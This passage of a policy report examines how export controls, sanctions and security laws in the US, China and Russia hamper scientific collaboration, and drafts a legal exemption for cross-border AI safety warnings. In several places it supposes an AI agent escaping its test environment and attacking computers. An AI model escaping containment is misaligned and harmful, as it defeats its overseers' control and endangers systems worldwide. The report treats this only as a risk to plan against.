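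A Russian government decree of November 2025 sets out the procedure. The institute enters its project in a state database, and the science ministry has five days to pass the information to the FSB. The FSB has up to 60 days to examine it, and the ministry then has another five days to reply. This timetable comes from the news site Holod's *Российским ученым рекомендовали не ездить в «недружественные» страны* (2026), which gives 1 March 2026 as the start date. *Scientific Activities Involving Foreign Counterparties Will Be Subject to Coordination*, by the lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2025), gives 1 April for state-funded institutes and universities, and 1 September 2028 for everyone else.

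The duty applies to civilian research in fields on an official list. That list did not exist in December 2025, when lawyers were already advising clients about the decree. The lawyers expected the list to cover areas critical to national security and economic development, which could easily include AI.

In January 2026 Russia's science ministry sent institutes a letter advising them to refer invitations from "unfriendly" countries, which include the United States, so that officials could judge whether attendance was worthwhile. Meduza's *Минобрнауки РФ рекомендовало ученым согласовывать командировки в «недружественные страны»* (2026) cites a newspaper report linking the letter to Poland's arrest of the Russian archaeologist Alexander Butyagin. One university had reportedly frozen several trips before the letter arrived.

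### "Undesirable" organisations and foreign agents

Since 2015 Russian prosecutors have been able to declare a foreign organisation "undesirable". A Russian who takes part in its activities can be fined, and a repeat offence can bring a prison sentence. Prosecutors listed Bard College, an American college with a joint programme in St Petersburg, in 2021 and Yale University in 2025. A Russian researcher who was lawfully working with a Yale colleague before the listing risks a fine for continuing the same project. The listing works much like OFAC's SDN List, except that the Russian scientist's own government imposes the restriction.

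The law on foreign agents instead labels individuals. Officials can apply the label to people they consider to be under foreign influence, who must then report on their finances and may not teach at state institutions. They can also apply it to people who collect certain information that is not secret. On 27 November 2026 Kommersant's *ФСБ расширила перечень сведений, за сбор которых могут признать иноагентом* reported that the FSB had lengthened its list of such information. Vesti.ru's *ФСБ расширила список данных, передача которых считается угрозой безопасности РФ* describes the information as military and military-technical, and the additions it quotes concern people who sign contracts with the Defence Ministry. These additions have little to do with AI, but they illustrate how easily the FSB can extend its list.

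### Treason cases

A treason charge is the gravest risk for Russian scientists. Anatoly Maslov, a 77-year-old physicist who worked on hypersonic flight, was sentenced to 14 years for allegedly passing classified research to foreigners. According to Russian Life (2025), Alexander Lukanin was sentenced to seven and a half years in 2022 on accusations of passing technology to China. Russia's good relations with China did not protect him.

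Maslov was one of three scientists from the same Novosibirsk institute who were arrested. Their colleagues wrote in a 2023 open letter that the institute had repeatedly checked the men's papers and talks for restricted information and found none. Another of the three, Alexander Shiplyuk, who was sentenced to 15 years, said the material he was accused of revealing was freely available online. The courts heard the cases in secret, so outsiders cannot check the prosecutors' evidence or the scientists' account.

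Valeria Vetoshkina, a lawyer who works with the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, expects the new FSB procedure to hurt defendants. She told Russian Life that defence lawyers could previously at least point to approval by various commissions, but that working without the FSB's explicit permission will now add to the risk. The procedure might still help a defendant if it gave him written approval from the FSB, which investigates treason.

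Officials say the FSB needs to monitor the transfer of research abroad. Meduza's *Putin signs law giving FSB oversight of Russia's scientific collaboration abroad* (2025) reports that the bill's drafters denied it would affect "freedom of scientific creativity". Gennady Krasnikov, president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, endorsed the bill as serving national interests and promoting Russian science abroad, according to T-invariant's *Research Troops* (2025). The economist Andrey Yakovlev, quoted in The New Times, thinks the bill will frighten scientists into avoiding foreigners and sharply reduce their publications abroad.

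### How the American rules compare

American law has the broadest exemption for open research, because the exemption extends to unpublished results. China's academic exemption covers data but not controlled technology. Russia's clearance procedure does not exempt work intended for publication, but it applies only to research in the listed fields.

The difference is smaller in who can withdraw the protection. BIS can rewrite the fundamental-research exclusion without public comment, and the CAC could presumably change its provisions as quickly as it introduced them. But a statute and the First Amendment protect American scientists' exchange of finished papers, and their Chinese and Russian colleagues have no comparable protection that a court is likely to enforce against the security services.

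American rules are not always predictable either. The Technology Alert List used in visa screening is secret, and Anthropic had no warning of the June 2026 order. But an American can usually find out which rule the government is applying and challenge it in open court. Feng Tao, the Kansas chemist, eventually won his appeal, whereas Maslov's lawyers in Russia had to argue behind closed doors.

An American researcher who knows only the exemptions in US law could endanger a Chinese colleague by pressing him for an unpublished method or the details of an accident. She can instead publish her own findings for him to read, which requires nothing of him under Chinese law, and let him decide what he can safely send back.

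## How much US–China collaboration has fallen since 2018

American and Chinese scientists published nearly a fifth fewer papers together in 2024 than in 2017, although the US exclusion for fundamental research stayed in force throughout. Researchers who have tried to measure the effect of American policy find that it harmed scientists with Chinese ties, probably more through fear than through any formal ban.

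### Joint papers before and after the peak

The number of joint papers, those with at least one author at an American institution and one at a Chinese institution, grew by at least 10% a year from 2005 to 2017. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* cites National Science Foundation figures showing a peak of about 55,000 joint papers in 2017 and about 45,000 in 2022. Clarivate, a company that indexes scientific journals, recorded a fall of nearly 20% between 2017 and 2024. The two sources may count papers differently, but together they suggest that the number dropped quickly, then leveled off and did not recover after the pandemic.

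Between 2017 and 2024, American scientists' joint papers with colleagues in the European Union rose by 21%. Those with Japan held steady and those with India nearly doubled, so American scientists were not withdrawing from foreign collaboration in general.

The Quincy Institute regrets the fall and wants more scientific contact with China. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that tracks research in critical technologies, sees a similar fall as evidence that policies to protect research are having an effect. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that joint work in those technologies peaked in 2019 and that the United States is still China's largest research partner.

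The fall varied greatly by subject. The Quincy Institute used Scopus, a publication database, to compare the topics of joint papers over ten years.

| Topic | Change in joint papers |
|---|---|
| Genetic associations and epidemiology | +78% |
| Liver disease | +56% |
| Seismic imaging | +42% |
| Urban transport | −46% |
| Water treatment by advanced oxidation | −46% |
| Advanced wireless communication | −54% |
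| Advanced neural network applications | −54% |

American security concerns could explain the falls in wireless and neural network research, but they explain the falls in water treatment and urban transport research less well. The Quincy Institute points out that several of the shrinking subjects, including transport and electronics, belong to Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for industrial self-reliance. Chinese scientists may therefore have been following their own government's priorities.

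The neural network figure is a rough guide to AI, because it covers one topic label and some authors may have moved to newer labels. Bucknall and colleagues reported that China was the Americans' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety, but that ranking does not show whether the number of joint papers rose or fell, or whether the field escaped the general decline. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their figures stop before any effect of the more recent restrictions.

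### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a program to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said it would address threats to universities and research institutions as well as to companies and defense. *Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union (28)* (2022) reports that the department linked about 60% of all trade secret theft cases to China in some way.

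MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative. About 150 academics came under investigation and about two dozen faced charges, most of them scientists of Chinese origin. Many of the academic cases concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than stolen secrets. Prosecutors won the case against Charles Lieber but dropped the one against Gang Chen. On 23 February 2022 the department ended the initiative under that name and adopted a broader strategy against threats from foreign states, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

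Thorp (2022), editor of the *Science* journals, argued in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that prosecutors had found very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. A defender could reply that there were few thefts to prosecute because the initiative deterred them, though nobody has shown that it did.

The medical research funder NIH ran a parallel campaign. On 20 August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to American universities asking them to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 NIH had inquired into at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases involved China. Some of the scientists lost their grants or jobs. A later director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, as *Pandora's Box* recounts.

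The two campaigns directly affected a few hundred people, far too few to account for 10,000 missing papers a year. If they caused much of the fall, they did so by frightening scientists who had not been investigated.

### Four attempts to isolate the effect of policy

Two of the main studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Economists used the same kind of comparison to study the First World War. A pandemic that hurts both groups equally does not affect the result.

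*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 senior authors in the American life sciences who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. It tracked both groups' papers from 2015 to 2021. After the NIH inquiries began, the scientists with Chinese partners published about 2% fewer papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, than the comparison group. Citations to their papers fell by about 10%. The gap opened in 2019, a year before the pandemic, and the loss of Chinese partners did not lead to more work with other countries.

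The drop in citations is hard to interpret. These scientists may have done less important work, or others may have become reluctant to cite them. Those with Chinese partners had also started with about three times as many citations as the comparison group. Jia and colleagues reweighted the data to make the groups more alike and got similar results. But they identified scientists by their past co-authors, not by whether NIH had investigated them, so their estimate includes the effects of anything else that hurt people with Chinese partners after 2018, such as disruption in Chinese laboratories.

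Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, studied a longer chain of effects, from students choosing a university to scientists citing each other's work. They ended their data in 2019, which rules out the pandemic, and treated 2016 as the start of the tensions. In their 2025 revision they made four main comparisons:

- **Students.** Using online CVs, they compared doctoral students with Chinese names to other doctoral students. The first group became 15% less likely to enter an American programme, a fall of 3.5 percentage points. More of them went to other English-speaking countries, but no more than before enrolled in China.
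- **Graduates.** Graduates of American universities with Chinese names became 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States.
- **Citations.** Teams in China cited American papers less, relative to British ones. The decline was steepest for recent, highly cited work. American teams cited Chinese papers about as often as before, with British teams as the comparison.
- **Output.** Scientists in the United States with Chinese names published 8 to 11% less than similar colleagues, and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. Scientists in China who had relied on American research showed no clear decline.

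Student enrolment began to fall in 2016, two years before the China Initiative. Output also fell among scientists with no detectable ties to China, including some who were probably born in the United States. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility drove people away before officials restricted them. This explanation fits the pattern, but some of the evidence for it is thin. Their application data, for example, come from two universities, one in a Republican-leaning state and one in a Democratic-leaning state.

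Their other measures are also limited, because the researchers guessed ethnicity from names and scientists who post their CVs online are more active than average. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its estimates have changed. The first version estimated a loss of output of up to 6%, according to Lim (2024), a reporter at Fortune.

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors?*, used Scopus to study Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the China Initiative. After the initiative began, the average quality of both these researchers' papers and their co-authors fell. An earlier version of the paper also found that these researchers moved away from American partners and towards more basic research. These results may differ from Flynn and colleagues' finding that scientists in China did not suffer because Flynn and colleagues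 grouped scientists by whose papers they cited, and could observe only one year after the initiative began. A scientist can keep reading American papers after losing an American partner. The decline is also hard to attribute to the China Initiative alone, because the NIH letter, the trade war and new visa limits for Chinese students all came in the same year.

The fourth study, *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), measured fear directly by surveying 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The survey had no comparison group, and the researchers warned in their 2022 preprint that the sample probably exaggerated the fear, since worried people have more reason to answer.

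A separate 2021 survey, which Flynn and colleagues cite, did include other scientists. About 51% of the Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of US government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others. That gap makes it unlikely that the worry in the larger survey was due entirely to who chose to answer.

### What else could explain the fall

The decline began before the pandemic. Joint papers peaked in 2017, and the gap that Jia and colleagues measured opened in 2019. The pandemic probably deepened the decline, because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries did. But collaboration had not recovered by 2024, more than a year after the borders reopened.

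**China's growing self-sufficiency** is a stronger rival explanation for the decline. In 2000 more than 35% of Chinese papers had a foreign co-author, and by 2023 fewer than 18% did, as Chinese laboratories improved and needed less outside help. China's last two five-year plans also had no separate section on international scientific cooperation, unlike the plan before them, though the Quincy Institute cautions against reading this as a loss of interest. But this long trend cannot easily explain a sudden turn in 2017, after twelve years of fast growth in joint papers with Americans. Chinese scientists have also strengthened ties with countries such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia while working less with Americans, according to ASPI, so they have not simply withdrawn from foreign research.

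**Changed incentives for Chinese authors** may account for part of the later decline. In March 2020 the Chinese government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals, so a joint paper in an American journal did less for a Chinese scientist's career. This change also came after the peak, and it should have reduced joint papers with Europeans as well as Americans.

Migration complicates the count. If a chemist holds posts in both Boston and Nanjing, each paper she writes alone counts as a US–China paper. If she gives up the Boston post, her solo papers count as purely Chinese, even though she still talks to the same people. The share of US–China papers that had authors from other countries, or authors with both an American and a Chinese address, fell between 2018 and 2021. *Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union (28)* takes this as a possible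 sign that fewer scientists held two posts. Some of these scientists may have given up a post because NIH was asking about it, so the effect is still partly due to policy. But according to Xie and colleagues, Chinese-born scientists were already returning to China in growing numbers before 2018, and part of that movement would have happened anyway.

American policy and the hostility around it probably caused a substantial part of the fall, but nobody has reliably estimated the share. The best evidence is the contrast with other countries' papers and the decline in 2019 among scientists with Chinese partners. Proclamation 10043, from 2020, and the NSF ban on work with listed institutions, from 2026, came too late to explain the start of the fall.

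### What the exclusion did for them

The exclusion for fundamental research let an American scientist share unpublished results with a Chinese colleague in 2019 just as it had in 2015, but joint papers still fell. The exclusion takes research outside export control, but it doesn't stop a grant agency from asking questions, a prosecutor from examining a disclosure form or a university from worrying. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, mostly senior and about half of Chinese heritage. Several said they could still work with China while holding federal grants, but thought it too risky because officials might seize on any mistake in their reporting. Some had to consult their universities repeatedly as the rules changed. Others gave up the projects they considered their best and turned to different subjects.

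The subject figures also show that the exclusion had little effect on which fields lost collaboration. It covers publishable work on neural networks and earthquakes equally, yet joint papers on neural networks fell by half while those on seismic imaging grew by 42%.

A defender of the exclusion could argue that collaboration would have fallen much further without it. About 45,000 joint papers a year is still a lot of contact for two countries in a trade war. If the exclusion had ended in 2018, some laboratories might have stopped admitting Chinese students to avoid the cost of checking what they learned, and projects with Entity List institutes would have suffered most.

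This argument is plausible but hard to test. The exclusion covered every field throughout the period, so researchers have no similar scientists who lost it to use as a comparison. The case is strongest for fields such as AI and wireless communication, where unpublished results are more likely to be on the control list. Seismologists would probably have lost less without the exclusion. US–China collaboration on neural networks fell by half even with it, so a researcher in that field may reasonably doubt how much protection it gave, while a university lawyer may reasonably fear that collaboration would have fallen further without it.

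Both readings can be true. The exclusion kept joint research legal for those who continued, but it could not make every scientist feel safe enough to do it. If the American researcher in the running example has seen a colleague in her department lose a grant over a form, she may not discuss her test method until the paper is out. A warning that depends on the same regular contact would also be delayed.

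## UN humanitarian exemptions and a standing exemption for AI safety

Aid workers often have to deal with people under sanctions, who in some countries control the roads, ministries and hospitals. The UN Security Council used to allow such dealings one country or one project at a time. In December 2022 it adopted a standing exemption for humanitarian aid under all its asset freezes, including future ones, and both China and the United States voted for it. The exemption is a recent case of rival governments agreeing in advance to keep one kind of contact lawful, though it does not protect scientists. Aid groups have since learned how banks and lawyers treat such an agreement.

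### From single permissions to a standing exemption

A UN asset freeze requires every member state to stop people from giving money or other resources to anyone on the sanctions list. An aid group could breach a freeze by paying a road toll to a listed armed group, or an electricity bill to a ministry whose head was on the list. Under some sanctions, such as those on North Korea, an aid group could ask a committee of Security Council members to approve a particular project. Approval took time, and one member could hold up the request.

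The Council made its first general exception in March 2010, when resolution 1916 lifted the freeze in Somalia for payments for urgent humanitarian aid by the UN, its agencies and their partners. Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, held much of the south, and the UN added it to the sanctions list a few weeks later. The exemption was for twelve months, and the Council kept renewing it.

The Taliban took power in Afghanistan in August 2021, and several of the new ministers were on the UN sanctions list. That December the Council adopted resolution 2615, which created an open-ended exemption for humanitarian aid and other work that supports basic human needs. Debarre (2024), in *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions*, credits it with enabling a Red Cross programme that supported 33 hospitals serving 26 million people. The Council wrote a similar exemption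 into its new sanctions on Haiti in October 2022. By then aid groups had spent years documenting how sanctions harmed their work, and they wanted one rule for every country.

### What resolutions 2664 and 2761 allow

Ireland and the United States drafted resolution 2664, which the UN Security Council adopted on 9 December 2022 by fourteen votes to none, with India abstaining. Konstandakis's *UN Security Council, Resolution 2664 on Humanitarian Exemptions to UN Sanctions Regime* reproduces the text. The resolution permits payments, goods and services necessary to deliver humanitarian aid on time or to support basic human needs. It protects the bank that processes a payment as well as the charity that sends it.

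Only certain organisations qualify:

- the UN and its agencies, and other international organisations;
- humanitarian bodies with observer status at the UN General Assembly, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, and their members;
- charities that receive money from governments or international bodies and take part in UN aid plans.

Their employees, grantees and partners have the same protection while they do this work, and a sanctions committee can add other groups. During the debate, the United Arab Emirates' delegate admitted that the list might leave out some genuine aid organisations.

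In return, the Council asked these organisations to make reasonable efforts to minimise any benefit to people on the sanctions list. The Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN's senior aid official, briefs each sanctions committee once a year. Aid groups don't need permission before acting, but they have 60 days to answer the Coordinator's requests for information. HLS PILAC's *Interpretive Note on Resolution 2664* (2023), written at Harvard Law School, points out that the Council rejected a "zero-tolerance" approach and accepted that some money would reach sanctioned people, because stopping every such payment would also stop the aid.

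The exemption also applies to every future asset freeze unless the Council explicitly decides otherwise, so aid groups no longer have to argue for it again in each new crisis. The Treasury's 2004 publishing license had no such rule.

China, France, India, Kenya and Russia had doubts about including the sanctions on al-Qaeda and the Islamic State (ISIL), so the Council at first applied the exemption to those sanctions for only two years. India's delegate said terrorist groups in her region had reinvented themselves as charities to escape sanctions (United Nations, *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption to Asset Freeze*, 2022).

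On 6 December 2024 the Council adopted resolution 2761, this time unanimously, and removed the time limit. According to IPI Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024), only Russia appears to have asked for another two-year term. The drafters met some of the doubters' concerns. Aid groups must now try to "eliminate or in any event minimize" benefits to listed people, and the Coordinator's briefings must cover the effect on aid recipients. According to Security Council Report (2024), the drafters apparently added the line about recipients to accommodate Russia and the requirement for regular briefings to accommodate France.

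### Whether banks and aid groups behaved differently

Most of the early evidence comes from aid groups. Debarre reports that in Libya and north-west Syria, money-transfer companies that had refused aid groups began to accept them. In Yemen one organisation got its blocked payments released by explaining the exemption to the bank's head of compliance. The Norwegian Refugee Council found that banks investigated 40% fewer of its payments in the months after the resolution.

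The improvement did not last. By November 2023 the same organisation reported that banks' refusals and restrictions had risen by 300%, probably because of outside events and the practices of some of the banks that pass payments between countries. Another obstacle may be time. One organisation told Debarre that the 2010 Somali exemption had only recently changed the behaviour of the people the organisation dealt with, which suggests that a new exemption could take more than a decade to work.

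A wider survey, run in October 2024 by ICVA, a network of aid organisations, was more discouraging (cited in Spencer and Alderson, 2025, *Financial access challenges specific to non-profit organisations, notably local and faith-based organisations*). About 80% of respondents knew of resolution 2664, but only 10% had noticed any change in the difficulty of transferring money. More than half could not say whether the resolution had affected their work.

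Neither kind of evidence is very strong. The success stories come from groups that wanted the Council to renew the exemption, and the survey did not compare its respondents with groups outside the exemption. IPI Global Observatory's *One Year On* (2023) also warns that it is hard to credit any improvement to the resolution alone. Together, the stories and the survey suggest that the exemption helped people who were already trying to make a payment and needed an argument to use with a bank, but did much less for small groups that banks did not want as customers.

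No exemption removes all of banks' reasons for refusing. In 2023 the US Treasury found that banks drop such customers mainly because their accounts make little profit, according to Charity & Security Network, an American group that campaigns for charities' access to banking. The Network also notes that the exemptions do not cover money-laundering rules and that bank examiners still treat some charities as high-risk. NRC's *Recommendations to address derisking of humanitarian transfers* adds that bank supervisors know little about the exemptions.

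Aid groups, governments and UN sanctions experts also reported no evidence that the exemption had caused aid to be stolen or had greatly increased benefits to listed groups, as had been feared. The American delegate told the Council in 2024 that Washington had seen "no concrete evidence of significant aid diversion", according to the UN's *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2761 (2024), Security Council Approves Continued Humanitarian Exemption* (2024). Stolen aid is hard to trace in a war zone, so these reports don't prove that none was stolen.

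### What the UN exemption leaves out

Resolution 2664 covers only UN asset freezes. It does not affect UN travel bans, arms embargoes, export controls, or sanctions that a country imposes on its own. China's delegate said in 2022 that these national sanctions were the greatest legal and political risk to aid agencies. Some governments have copied the exemption into their own rules. OFAC added general licenses for charities to most American programmes in December 2022, and the European Union put exemptions in 34 of its 41 programmes, 31 of them in the resolution's exact words.

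The UN has no sanctions programme against China or Russia, and each could veto one. The Security Council therefore has no restriction to lift for the two scientists in the running example. UN sanctions do apply to North Korea, but an exemption for food and medicine would not help a physicist there. A UN agency might be able to help a North Korean hospital repair computers that an AI agent had damaged, because that would support basic human needs.

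The resolution is more useful to AI safety as a model. American and Chinese diplomats agreed on which acts to protect, on reporting them afterward, and on a rule that would cover future sanctions. But they were exempting food and medicine. Two American export-control exemptions, which cover information about software flaws and technical standards, come closer to what AI researchers would need.

### Reporting software flaws across borders

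In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control "intrusion software", roughly tools that get past a computer's defences, and the technology for developing it. The wording unintentionally applied to security researchers too. Someone who finds a flaw in foreign software often has to explain to its maker how an attack would work, and that explanation can count as technology for developing intrusion software.

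BIS proposed an American version in 2015. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, industry and Congress strongly resisted it, and BIS went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In 2017 the members agreed to exclude technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". BIS adopted the new text in October 2021 and created a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE).

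According to HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021), vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to fix it. Incident response means giving necessary information about a security incident to the people responsible for repairing the damage. Both definitions depend on the information's purpose, and neither requires the recipient to live in a friendly country.

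ACE is stricter about recipients. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* shows that an American may use the exception to report a flaw to a private company in China, but usually not to a Chinese government body. Government bodies include state-run research institutes and, for most countries that Washington distrusts, the national team that responds to computer emergencies. The exception does not cover exports to Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or any material that the sender knows someone will use to break into computers without permission.

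The exclusion agreed at Wassenaar works differently because it is part of the control entry. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) explains that it therefore applies no matter who receives the technology, including governments. An American could rely on it to explain a flaw to China's emergency response team, but not to send the team a working attack tool.

Neither provision would probably help the colleague in the running example, because his institute is on the Entity List. ACE generally does not apply to listed parties. The Wassenaar exclusion removes an explanation from one entry on the Commerce Control List, but the explanation remains subject to the EAR, so the American would still need a license.

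### Standards meetings with listed companies

The rules on technical standards do cover listed parties. When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American engineers were no longer sure what they could say in standards committees that included Huawei's engineers. Those committees write the specifications that let phones and networks from different makers work together.

BIS relaxed the rule in steps. The first step listed in *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024), a commentary from the law firm Wiley, is a temporary general license of May 2019 for work with Huawei on 5G standards. In June 2020, a rule let Americans release certain low-level technology and software to Huawei for international standards. The September 2022 rule applied to parties on the Entity List more generally and, according to WTTL's *Standards Export Control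 Rule Published*, also covered some encryption technology.

In July 2024 BIS went further and removed certain technology and software for standards work from the EAR, whichever listed party receives it. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024) explains that the standard must be published, or the participants must intend to publish it. The exclusion for fundamental research often leaves out company engineers, but because this condition applies to the finished standard, an engineer could describe an unpublished method to a committee that included a listed Chinese institute, even if her employer never published the details.

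The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created its exemptions for standards work and intrusion software to serve American interests. Officials justified the interim rule *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) by the need to keep Americans influential in standards bodies. American companies led the complaints in the dispute over intrusion software. Nobody obtained either exemption by arguing that contact with China was good in itself.

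Some AI safety work fits the 2024 rule. The joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC has both American and Chinese members, and it could develop a common definition of an AI incident or a protocol for testing models. Two scientists working alone would probably have to take their method to such a body before they could call it a standard. Most sensitive technology, which BIS controls for reasons beyond terrorism, stays restricted even within standards bodies.

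### Proposals for AI

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) makes the closest existing proposal. American AI companies test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon, and many of the experts they need are Canadian, British or European. Showing those experts the results can count as a deemed export. A license can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests within weeks.

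The three lawyers want BIS and the State Department to exempt approved organisations that run such tests. The organisations would screen their staff, keep records for the government and accept audits. The lawyers suggest the exemption might be limited to people from low-risk countries. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a similar general permission for tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

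That exemption would help a British tester in California but almost certainly not a scientist in Shanghai. Proposals about China mostly concern what the US and China should discuss and rarely address the law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited sharing of emerging threats and of ways to test for dangerous abilities, and private dialogues on less sensitive subjects. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adds methods for keeping a model inside a safe environment. It also endorses a proposal by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that the two countries act in "parallel", so that neither makes its safety measures depend on the other's.

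Nobody appears to have published a legal exemption for AI safety exchange between rivals. Anyone who drafted one would first have to deal with the security objection.

### Safety findings that reveal capability

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that safety work can help a rival build stronger models. Developers can train a model to carry out cyberattacks by using a test designed to check whether models help with them. Interpretability research, which examines a model's inner workings to check that it is safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs help developers who are short of computing power, and American chip controls are meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers.

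This objection is harder to answer than India's objection about aid. A militia that steals a truck of flour gains only that flour, but a laboratory that learns a better design can use it in every later model, and nobody can take it back. The Security Council could tolerate some losses of aid because each one was small and the alternative was hunger, but officials cannot assume that each leak about AI would be small.

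They would also worry about which way knowledge would flow. The Carnegie Endowment notes that technical research on frontier AI safety has deep roots in the United States and is newer in China, so Americans would probably teach more than they learned at first. But Americans would also gain if a Chinese laboratory avoided an accident, since an escaped AI agent could attack computers anywhere.

The objection applies more strongly to some of what the scientists might share than to the rest. A glossary of incidents teaches nobody to build a model. A warning carries somewhat more risk, because a rival who hears that a safeguard failed may try the same method on other American laboratories that use that safeguard. The sender can reduce this danger by warning those laboratories first, as security researchers do when they tell a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. The risk is greatest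 with test questions about weapons and hacking, and with methods that draw out a model's full abilities, and the objection would be justified if an exemption covered them.

### A draft exemption

An American exemption based on these precedents might contain the following terms.

| Part | Draft wording | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Anyone may tell a person in any country about an AI incident or a flaw in a model's safeguards, and may add what that person needs to contain or repair it. | Vulnerability disclosure and incident response |
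| Research | Universities, institutes and companies that register with BIS may exchange definitions, test methods, test questions and scores with foreign scientists, and may work on them together. | The list of organisations in resolution 2664; the standards rules |
| Excluded content | Model weights, training code and chip designs; access to unreleased models; working attack code; instructions for making weapons; test questions about weapons or hacking; methods that mainly make a model more capable. | The security objection |
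| Care | The sender makes reasonable efforts to avoid helping a military programme. | Resolution 2664 |
| Carriers | E-mail, cloud and telephone companies may carry these messages. | The protection for banks in resolution 2664 |
| Reporting | The sender keeps a copy of anything unpublished and gives it to BIS within ten days. Nobody needs approval beforehand. | Yearly briefings under resolution 2664 |
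| Legal form | Congress puts these acts outside the sanctions and export-control statutes, including for sanctions that a President adopts later. BIS may suspend the exemption for one recipient by a published order that gives reasons. | The Berman Amendment; the rule for future asset freezes |

Warnings need the widest protection because nobody knows in advance who will find the next escaped agent. It might be a student or a small company that never thought to register. Joint research can wait a week for registration, and registration lets officials exclude front organisations, which were India's worry about charities.

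The reporting rule has to allow for China's Data Security Law, which may stop the Chinese colleague from giving data to BIS. If the American had to hand over the colleague's replies, the colleague might be safer not replying. The draft therefore requires the American to submit only their own messages. Some American officials would consider this too little, because they would see only the American's side of the conversation.

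In some cases it will be hard to distinguish finding a danger from making a model more capable. BIS could publish examples, as it does for other rules, and accept a sender's judgement if she wrote down her reasons before sending. Without some protection for honest mistakes, university lawyers would refuse anything that needed judgement, and the exemption would protect only material that had worried nobody in the first place.

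The exemption should be a statute because agencies can withdraw anything weaker, as OFAC did when it suspended its academic licenses for Iran. The statute would also have to bind BIS when it writes to a single company, since the June 2026 letter to Anthropic took effect within hours. It should state that giving a warning does not breach the conditions of a federal grant.

Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon, because most of its recent bills on research with China add restrictions. BIS could adopt much of the draft without Congress, alongside the exclusion for fundamental research, and OFAC could add a matching license to each sanctions programme. Both could act within months, though a later administration could quickly reverse the changes. A temporary rule would still let lawyers study the exemption before a crisis, which matters if people take as long to trust it as they took to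 trust the one in Somalia.

Beijing would need its own exemption to protect the Chinese colleague, and it would have to cover technology exports and "important data" as well as academic data. Under Sheehan's parallel approach, neither government would have to wait for the other.

### The draft in three stages of hostility

In a time of tension like the present, the colleague's institute is on the Entity List but under no stricter restrictions. In a sanctions emergency, the President uses IEEPA against China and OFAC adds the institute to the SDN List. In a declared war, the wartime rules of the Trading with the Enemy Act also apply. The table assumes that Congress has enacted the draft.

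| Item | Tension | Sanctions emergency | Declared war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | Lawful without the draft | Lawful without the draft | License needed to send it to him |
| Unpublished test method | Lawful, including harmless private questions | Lawful under the statute; insecure under a general license | License needed, and unlikely |
| Access to an unreleased model | Outside the draft | Forbidden | Forbidden |
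| Warning of an incident | Lawful, with repair details | Lawful, with repair details | License needed, or officials send it |

The draft would make the most practical difference in periods of tension. It would let the American send a listed institute the private questions from her test for factual errors without a license, but she would still have to keep any promise of secrecy she had made to a developer.

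She still could not give him the unreleased model. But if the model escaped from its test environment, she could e-mail him the details of the failed safeguard that night. At present she would have to either wait for a license or publish the details for everyone.

If China then blockaded Taiwan and the President declared an emergency, the Berman Amendment would still protect the finished paper. The new statute would keep joint work on the test method lawful until Congress changed it. Under a general license alone, that work would be lawful only as long as OFAC allowed it.

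Companies' caution would become the main obstacle. An e-mail company might close every account at the institute on the day of the listing, as banks closed charities' accounts. The draft protects the company but does not require it to provide a service. The Treasury could reduce the confusion by preparing its guidance before the sanctions begin. When the United States announced sanctions on Yemen's Houthi movement in January 2024, it delayed them for thirty days so that officials could finish the humanitarian exemptions and explain them to banks and suppliers. A President facing a blockade would be less willing to wait, but OFAC could write the guidance now and publish it on the first day.

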